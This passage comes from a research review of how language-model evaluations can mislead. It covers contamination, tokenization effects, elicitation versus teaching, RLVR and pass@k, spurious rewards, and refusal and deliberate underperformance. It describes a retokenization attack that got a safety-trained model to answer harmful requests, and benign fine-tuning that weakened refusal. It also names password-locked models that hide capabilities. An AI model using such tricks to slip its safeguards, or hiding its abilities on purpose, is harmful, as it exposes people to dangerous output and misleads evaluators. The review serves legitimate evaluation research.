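But these "before" scores come from the papers that introduced the models, which may have used other prompts, length limits or extractors, so some of the narrowing could come from a change in test conditions. Even after the practice, versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training does improve reasoning.

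The models practised on the benchmark's own questions, so they might have adapted to those questions in particular. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practise on 250 MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer may make its answers more consistent as well as making the task familiar. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 32 attempts and scatters the rest among various wrong answers. If it learns to give its most common answer every time, its average accuracy on that question rises from 44% to 100%, though it may have read the question correctly all along. Some models also improve under reinforcement learning with uninformative rewards, so a gain from practice without an answer key does not by itself measure how badly a model misread the items.

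The same practice can also fail for one model and not for another. On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled example for a different small model, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its rewards were high because its answers agreed with each other.

### Demands unrelated to the capability

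Developmental psychologists have long known that children can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it targets. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names but can't yet say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied this idea to 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

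Hu and Frank tested each of four abilities in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For number patterns and trick questions, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One trick question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. For word prediction, they measured the probability the model gave to the last word of a passage, either after a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next or directly, without that prompt. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave them.

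Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the added demands hurt smaller models more. The relation with size was statistically significant for every ability except the trick questions, though in Pythia, one of the five model families, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both abilities, the less demanding method gave better results early in training.

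Later work extends the argument. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking factors that can make a competent model fail. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, re-examine the n-back, a memory test in which the test taker says whether the current letter matches the one n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as n increased, which earlier researchers took as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis consider whether models fail such tests because they misunderstand the task.

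These findings suggest testing a model in a second response format. If fine-tuning raises its score on questions answered by letter but not on a cloze evaluation, the model has probably become better at answering by letter.

Guessing can make this check misleading. A model that knows nothing will choose correctly between two answers about half the time but will almost never write the correct answer without being shown the options, and this difference looks like hidden ability. Something similar happened with Hu and Frank's trick questions, where the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but preferred other answers much more strongly.

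A second response mode may also require knowledge that the first does not. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable during a model's training. The model could complete sentences with them after about 70,000 training steps and pick them out in multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it could verify statements of them only late in pretraining. A fact retrievable in one format did not always become retrievable in the others on schedule; it did so in 72.3% of the evaluated cases for multiple choice and 31.9% for sentence completion. If a model can store a fact in a form it can use for one kind of question but not another, a gain in only one mode could be a real but narrow gain in knowledge.

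### Items the model has met before

Contamination, the leaking of benchmark items into training data, changes what those items measure. Let p be the probability that a model solves an item by using the capability, and m the probability that it recalls the answer from training. If it works the item out only when recall fails,

P(correct) = m + (1 − m) × p

A strong model with p = 0.8 and a weak one with p = 0.4 differ by 40 points in their chance of success on an item that neither has seen. If both recall the answer half the time, their chances are 0.9 and 0.7, a difference of 20 points. If both always recall it, the difference is zero, and success on the item no longer depends on the capability.

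In test theory, an item's *discrimination* is how well it separates stronger from weaker test takers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposure to an item during training lowers its discrimination, and that easy items are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones, which specialists often write under controlled conditions. The hard items then hold most of the remaining information about capability.

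The obvious way to check for contamination is to reword the test items or write new ones, but this assumes that contamination consists of copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and fragments of solutions can remain in the training data even after developers remove exact copies of the test questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test items. These are texts that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. The search covered all of the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining text, yet it found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the harder problems from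 CodeForces. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a short text, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the items whose duplicates the model had seen and on the others. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates hardly changed the score. In a more realistic test, with 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 or 11 points.

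New items can fail as a check if their writers follow the same recipe as the original benchmark, because the model may have learned that recipe. A benchmark from a different source is a better test, and here the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. That evidence is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, close to the 24% it would get by guessing. The benchmark was too hard for the model to show whether its reasoning had improved.

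If the claim is that a model can solve puzzles like those in MuSR, the gain on unseen items counts as a new capability. But most people who cite the benchmark make a broader claim about reasoning.

### The same text in different pieces

A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens before a model processes it, and it normally divides the same text the same way every time. The word "arithmetic" might normally be one token, for example, but it could also be split into "arith" and "metic", or into single letters. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) used such retokenizations to change how a model encodes a text without changing the text itself.

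One experiment measured how splitting a single token in a sentence changed the probability that OLMo-2-7B gave to a particular continuation. Over 526 such splits in twenty sentences, the median effect was a drop of about 10%, but 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely, and one made it 56 times less likely. When a sentence had more than one split, the effect depended strongly on the sentence. A change in encoding may therefore help on some test items and hurt on others.

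Wolf and colleagues then gave harmful requests to a version of the model that its developers had trained to refuse them. The model never gave an unsafe response with the normal tokenization. When random splits added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave unsafe responses in 22.8% of attempts. The rate was 40% when a search program chose the splits to defeat refusals.

To find out what retokenization had disrupted, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests, a signal associated with refusal. The other identified the topic of a harmful request. They fitted both on normally tokenized text and left them unchanged.

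| Tokenization of harmful requests | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Splits chosen by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The model therefore lost some information about the topic, but the search damaged this information no more than random splits did. It damaged the refusal signal much more. When the researchers added the missing pattern back into the model's activity for requests that had produced unsafe responses, the model refused 79% of them. The model could still refuse, but the altered encoding had failed to trigger the refusal.

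Wolf and colleagues could also repair the problem by fine-tuning the model to respond to retokenized prompts as its original version responded to normal ones. A new search against the trained model produced unsafe responses to only 2% of requests, and the old refusal probe worked again on 92% of them. The training needed no new answers from people, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on other benchmarks. Training on harmless prompts alone left the unsafe rate at 31.5%, even though it made the model's internal activity on retokenized harmful requests much more like its normal activity.

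Evaluators could also use retokenization as a check, by giving a model the same items in several tokenizations before and after training. A gain that appears only with the normal tokenization may depend on that encoding. But models are rarely trained on other tokenizations, so a low score may only mean that the model can't read the item in that form. Evaluators also need a way to feed tokens directly to the model, which many commercial services do not offer.

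The experiments also expose a problem with rewording test items to detect contamination. Rewording changes the tokens, and even small changes can affect a model's responses. Eight random character substitutions raised the model's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 19.5%. A model may therefore do worse on reworded items because it encodes them differently, even if it never memorised the originals. Evaluators can estimate the size of this effect by writing new items, which the model can't have memorised, and measuring how far its score falls when those items are reworded.

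## Bringing out a capability versus teaching it

A model can understand a test question and still not use a capability that would solve it. Suppose two models each score 20% on an arithmetic benchmark, then 80% after training on the same 1,000 solved problems. The first model could already do long multiplication when it wrote out the steps, but it usually answered immediately and incorrectly. Training elicited this latent capability. The second model had no reliable method for long multiplication until training taught it one. We can't tell from the scores which model learned long multiplication, because both models have the same scores before and after training.

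How quickly a model improves might show whether a capability is being brought out or taught. A few examples could be enough to make a model that already knows a procedure write out its steps, whereas a model that doesn't know it has to learn the whole procedure.

### Measuring how much the training supplied

Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike turned this idea into a measure called excess description length, or EDL, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It starts from the model's loss on each training example, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability:

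loss = −log₂ P(correct answer)

The unit is the bit. A probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits, and a probability of about 0.71 gives a loss of 0.5 bits. For n training examples,

EDL = (loss₁ − L) + (loss₂ − L) + … + (lossₙ − L)

Here lossᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

An example shows why this measures information. Alice wants to send Bob the answers to n problems. Bob has the questions, and both have the same untrained model. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, so the answer takes fewer bits if the model gave it a higher probability. Bob decodes it, they both train their copies of the model on it, and they go on to the next. At the end, Bob has the trained model as well as the answers. EDL is the length of Alice's whole message minus the number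 of bits that n new answers would take with the trained model.

Suppose that both of our arithmetic models start with a loss of 4 bits and finish with 0.5 bits. The first model's losses over the 1,000 examples are 4, then 1, then 0.5 for all the rest:

EDL = (4 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) + 998 × 0 = 4 bits

The second model's losses fall evenly from 4 to 0.5, so on average they are 1.75 bits above the final loss:

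EDL ≈ 1,000 × 1.75 = 1,750 bits

The second model absorbed over 400 times as much information from the same examples, although comparing the models before and after training would show no difference.

### Simple cases

In one of the toy cases Donoway and colleagues use to explain how EDL behaves, the training answers are random. If there are four equally likely answers, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2 bits on each new example. Training can't reduce this loss, even if the model memorises every answer it trains on, so EDL is zero on average. It can be negative if training makes the model worse at predicting new answers.

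In another case, a single example identifies which of several known rules the model should apply. Depending on the task, a good response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If the model can already produce all of these, training only has to establish which kind of response the task calls for. If the model starts with 16 equally likely rules that all give different answers, one example takes 4 bits to encode and determines which rule to use for every later question. A tiny amount of training can therefore produce a large improvement when the capability is latent.

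A yes-or-no answer can also identify which of 16 rules applies, if only one of them predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes". That answer had a probability of 1/16, so it supplies 4 bits. But "no" is far more likely and supplies very little, so the average is about 0.34 bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a label's average information about the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. This is a mistake, because a yes-or-no answer never supplies more than one bit on average.

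In a third case, a model learns the format of the answers before it learns the capability. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model quickly learns to write those words, and its loss drops even if it has learned no arithmetic. EDL per example may then fall at first and rise later, when the model starts to learn the arithmetic. Researchers who looked only at the early stage of training could mistake teaching for elicitation. The paper recommends calculating the loss only on the answer, not on the words around it.

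The later rise can happen because some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example covers one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, the model keeps failing on questions about the facts missing from its training examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more data when training elicits a capability, but often to rise first when it teaches one.

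### Limits of the measure

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model. If researchers make each update smaller, a model with a latent capability might need 500 examples instead of two to start using it. If its loss fell evenly from 4 to 0.5 over those examples, EDL would be 875 bits instead of 4. Comparisons between models are fair only if the models are trained with the same procedure.

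There is also no fixed number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins, since a model could learn a simple new rule, such as adding 7 to every answer, from very few examples. EDL is an average over all kinds of question, so a rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions saves only 0.01 bits per question. EDL can therefore be low even when a model improves greatly on a rare kind of problem. And because EDL measures only prediction, it can't show whether a model has learned a general procedure or exploits some regularity in the test.

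The paper uses the toy cases as illustrations and doesn't claim that neural networks learn in exactly these ways. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models show the same patterns. One way to do this is to use models whose latent capabilities researchers already know about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, for example, uses models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password.

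### Experiments with real models

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's maximum performance.

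Donoway and colleagues preview some of these results. Their models included Llama 3 versions with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5 to 14 billion. When they randomly shuffled the training answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers deliberately made a capability latent by teaching models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, before training them on a task that used it. The models then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and their EDL pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill, this is much better evidence than a correlation between EDL and a guess about what a model already knew.

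An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how much of the model could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight takes 32 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That leaves little room for a new skill, but could easily be enough to bring out one the model already has.

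### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with an answer to predict. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used another method, giving a model many attempts at each problem.

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which developers use to improve models' reasoning in mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In a common algorithm called GRPO, each solution then gets an "advantage":

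advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of eight solutions is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This makes it plausible that RLVR only strengthens what a model can already do. But learning from one problem might also help the model solve another that it could never solve before.

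To find out, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

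Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt during training, but fell with 256 attempts.

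Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RLVR-trained version could. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a process called distillation, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This result shows that pass@k can detect when training expands a model's capability.

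A model given many attempts may get a problem right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass a set of tests.

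### Can reinforcement learning add new solutions?

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while some it had previously solved stopped being solvable. If 10 problems in 100 become solvable and 12 stop being solvable, pass@256 falls by 2 percentage points. Restricting the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

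Some problems will go from unsolved to solved by luck. If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, even without training. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running two sets of 256 attempts per problem on the untrained model. The rise in overall pass@256 is harder to explain by luck, since chance changes from unsolved to solved and from solved to unsolved should roughly cancel.

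Another reply is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened a model that had already trained on solutions to the same questions, raising pass@1 but doing little for pass@k at larger k. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They suggest that this model had more left to discover because it had not seen the solutions. However, 32 attempts is fairly few by the standards of this dispute, and a gain at 32 can disappear at 256.

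Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary RLVR has this limitation and try to remove it. They estimate which problems a model barely solves or narrowly fails to solve in 256 attempts, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. They then apply reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeat the process for three rounds. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8.

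This is good evidence that a training programme can expand what a model solves in 256 attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can expand what a model solves. It is also unclear how much the model learned from the teacher. By the reasoning behind EDL, if 20 solutions per round are enough for such a large gain, the model may already have had much of the capability. Li and Liu argue that treating supervised training as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse, because what matters is whether the behaviour was accessible before training.

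Other results support the original conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems a model could solve before training but not afterwards. These are often the problems where repeated attempts would have helped most.

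In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined both the internals and the answers of OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. On GSM8K problems, its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Pass@256 was measured on 128 problems, so its rise amounts to three more problems solved.

Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained probes to detect them from its internal activity. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one kind of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, and they were similarly stable for the other two kinds. A probe that distinguished early from late checkpoints scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance during the intermediate steps. The researchers conclude that training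 changed how the model produced its answers without changing its reasoning.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Detecting planted mistakes with a probe tests only one aspect of arithmetic, and a model might improve in others. The first checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, so the comparison misses any earlier changes.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing solutions more likely. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning can do nothing else. The choice of problems and the earlier training seem to matter, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, so their results don't show what happens with larger models and much more training. A rise in pass@1 alone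 counts as a better capability only if the definition of capability requires reliable success.

### Rewards that carry no information about the answer

Training a model with random rewards can show how much of a gain depends on the information in the rewards. If the model still improves, it can't have learned from those rewards which solutions are correct.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain seem to depend on information about the answers. Rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

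Training with random rewards under GRPO tends to make a model's most likely habits even more likely, because a rule called clipping biases updates that should otherwise push the model in all directions equally. Clipping limits how far each update can change a token's probability, often to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, it pushes a probability up on average if it has dropped below the lower limit and down if it has passed the upper one. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the upward push remains. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes roughly balance.

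*Spurious Rewards* identifies reasoning in computer code as one such habit in Qwen models. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code reasoning from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy also rose. The model doesn't run the code, but it seems to do better when it sets out a problem this way. If this explanation is right, the training led the model to use more often a method it already had.

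Rewards for confidence, like Wang and Heckel's reward for the most common answer, need no answer key. Some of them reward the model for concentrating its probability on fewer tokens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares this to training with random rewards under clipping, which mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and several similar ones underestimated how well the models did before training. In their view, reinforcement learning should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt alone. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and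 colleagues themselves later reported that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default one. Since a prompt doesn't change the weights, that improvement must come from something the model could already do.

### Did Qwen remember the answers?

The ability the model already had may have been recall of the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue it. One problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then answered it correctly.

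| Given the first 60% of each problem | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so the models can't have been trained on them. These results leave little doubt that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, but they don't prove that recall caused the gains from random rewards.

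To test that, Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps each. The answers were often long decimals that the model would almost never get exactly right, so the researchers gave partial rewards for close answers. On problems with 5 and 10 steps, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, the trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original. This suggests that training did more than sharpen existing abilities, though the original might have done as well with more attempts.

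Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen on MATH-500 by making it retrieve memorised answers. But their new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure calculation, so code reasoning may help less with them than with word problems. They also found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt included the official chat template, which marks the turns in a conversation and was not used in training the base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance it had without the template.

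*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by tracing changes inside the network. But it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes what it sets out to explain. Recall, code reasoning and adapting to the prompt could all have contributed to the improvement, but none of them would mean that random rewards taught the model mathematics.

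### Rewards for format alone

A program can also reward a solution for putting its answer in the proper mathematical format, whether or not the answer is right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rewarding correct answers. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and the gain from format rewards as a share of the gain from correctness rewards.

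| Model | Before training | Format rewards | Correctness rewards | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

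Small differences here mean little, because one benchmark has only 30 problems and solving one more of them raises the average by 1.1 points.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps, when rewarding format worked as well as rewarding correct answers. After that, the model trained with format rewards hardly improved. When Xin and colleagues added a reward for solutions of moderate length, the model's average rose to 56.8%, higher than with rewards for correct answers. This version also improved considerably on three benchmarks that Wu and colleagues had found to be uncontaminated, so recall can't fully explain gains made without an answer key.

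Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge that a model already has. That fits the Qwen and DeepSeek results well, but correct rewards did clearly better for the other two models, by 8.3 points for OctoThinker and 5.2 for Mathstral. These extra points depended on information about which answers were right. They could come from new mathematical ability or from more reliable use of existing ability. Comparing the models' pass@k at large k would help determine which.

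## Refusal and deliberate underperformance

A model can lose marks on a question it is able to answer by refusing or by giving a worse answer than it could. Refusals are at least visible, so evaluators can calculate how much they might have lowered the score. In the earlier example of 100 questions about toxic chemicals, the model refused 70 and got 27 right, so it could answer between 27% and 97% of the test, depending on how many of the refused questions it could answer. After fine-tuning, it refused 10 and got 81 right, which gives a range of 81% to 91%, entirely within the earlier one.

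Ranges like these are safe but often too wide to be useful. To narrow them, researchers look for signs of the capability inside the model or try to get the model to use it.

### Why fine-tuned models refuse less

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less even when the training data is unrelated to refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, refused to explain how to rob a bank but began to write a plan after brief training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. When it was trained equally briefly on GSM8K instead, it still refused.

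The Alpaca training may have weakened the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have left that distinction intact and made the model less likely to refuse. Researchers can't tell which happened from the refusal rate. If they use refusals to measure how well a model recognises harmful requests, only the first would be a change in what they mean to measure.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They tested each version on 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests, and had two other language models judge the answers to the harmful ones. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, which the researchers count as weakened refusal. Training on general instructions caused most of these cases, while training on mathematics or medical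 questions seldom weakened refusal.

Training on instructions to improve a skill can therefore be fat-handed, because it may also make the model answer questions it used to refuse.

To look for the distinction inside the models, the researchers fitted probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user asked, and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the chat template. The model's activity at that second token determines the first token of its answer.

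They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / standard deviation

retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the requests as well as it did in the original model. The table also gives AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

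| | Last token of the request | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed where refusal weakened, using the original threshold | at most 3% | median 39% |

One version complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet at the end of the request the probe could still distinguish them almost perfectly from harmless ones. Just before the answer, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38.

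The drift also followed the models' behaviour closely. Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and retention just before the answer was −0.87. The pattern also held for individual requests, measured on a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the median position was 0.62 for requests the fine-tuned models refused and 0.39 for requests they complied with. At the end of the request, the ones they complied with were still at 0.95.

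Fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers, so some change in its activity just before the answer is expected. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was long or short. Just before the answer, this probe's retention was 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbed activity at this point in general, but the harmfulness signal tracked refusal much more closely than the length signal did.

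The result at the end of the request is slightly less clear than the table suggests, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and the probes could partly rely on differences in style. On requests from other collections, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and where refusal had weakened, median retention was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests seems to have mostly survived. The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might have different effects.

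### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe is one that researchers fit on one model and apply unchanged to a modified version. Fitting a new probe on the modified version would answer a different question.

Suppose that two numbers describe a model's internal activity. Before fine-tuning, the first number is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a probe trained to tell them apart uses that number. Fine-tuning then moves the signal to the second number. A frozen probe, which is kept unchanged, will now fail even though the activity contains as much information as before, but a probe refitted after fine-tuning will find the signal. The frozen probe therefore tests whether the information is still available in its original form, while the refitted probe tests whether it is available in any form that a probe of that type can read.

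Cao and colleagues used both frozen and refitted probes. In model versions with weakened refusal, median retention just before the answer was 0.38 for the frozen probes and 0.67 for the refitted ones. Refitting therefore recovered 0.29 of the 0.62 that the frozen probes lost, so about half of the lost signal had changed form.

The form in which a model originally represented information may matter more for predicting behaviour, because the rest of the network learned to use that form. But fine-tuning can change the rest of the network too, so the model might keep using information that a frozen probe can no longer detect.

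Even a perfect probe shows only that researchers can extract information from a model. The model may not use that information. For example, Cao and colleagues' length probe had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 just before the answer in the original models, but word count is unlikely to determine whether those models refuse. Researchers can also extract information about harmfulness from base models, which have had no training in refusal. The signal at the end of the request could therefore survive fine-tuning without affecting the answer.

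It is also unclear exactly what the two sets of probes measure. Cao and colleagues tested them on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. In the original models, the probes just before the answer flagged 47–83% of these requests as harmful, while the probes at the end of the request flagged 1–6%. The probes just before the answer seem to detect the model's tendency to refuse, whatever the reason. The probes at the end of the request depend more on content, but they flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets.

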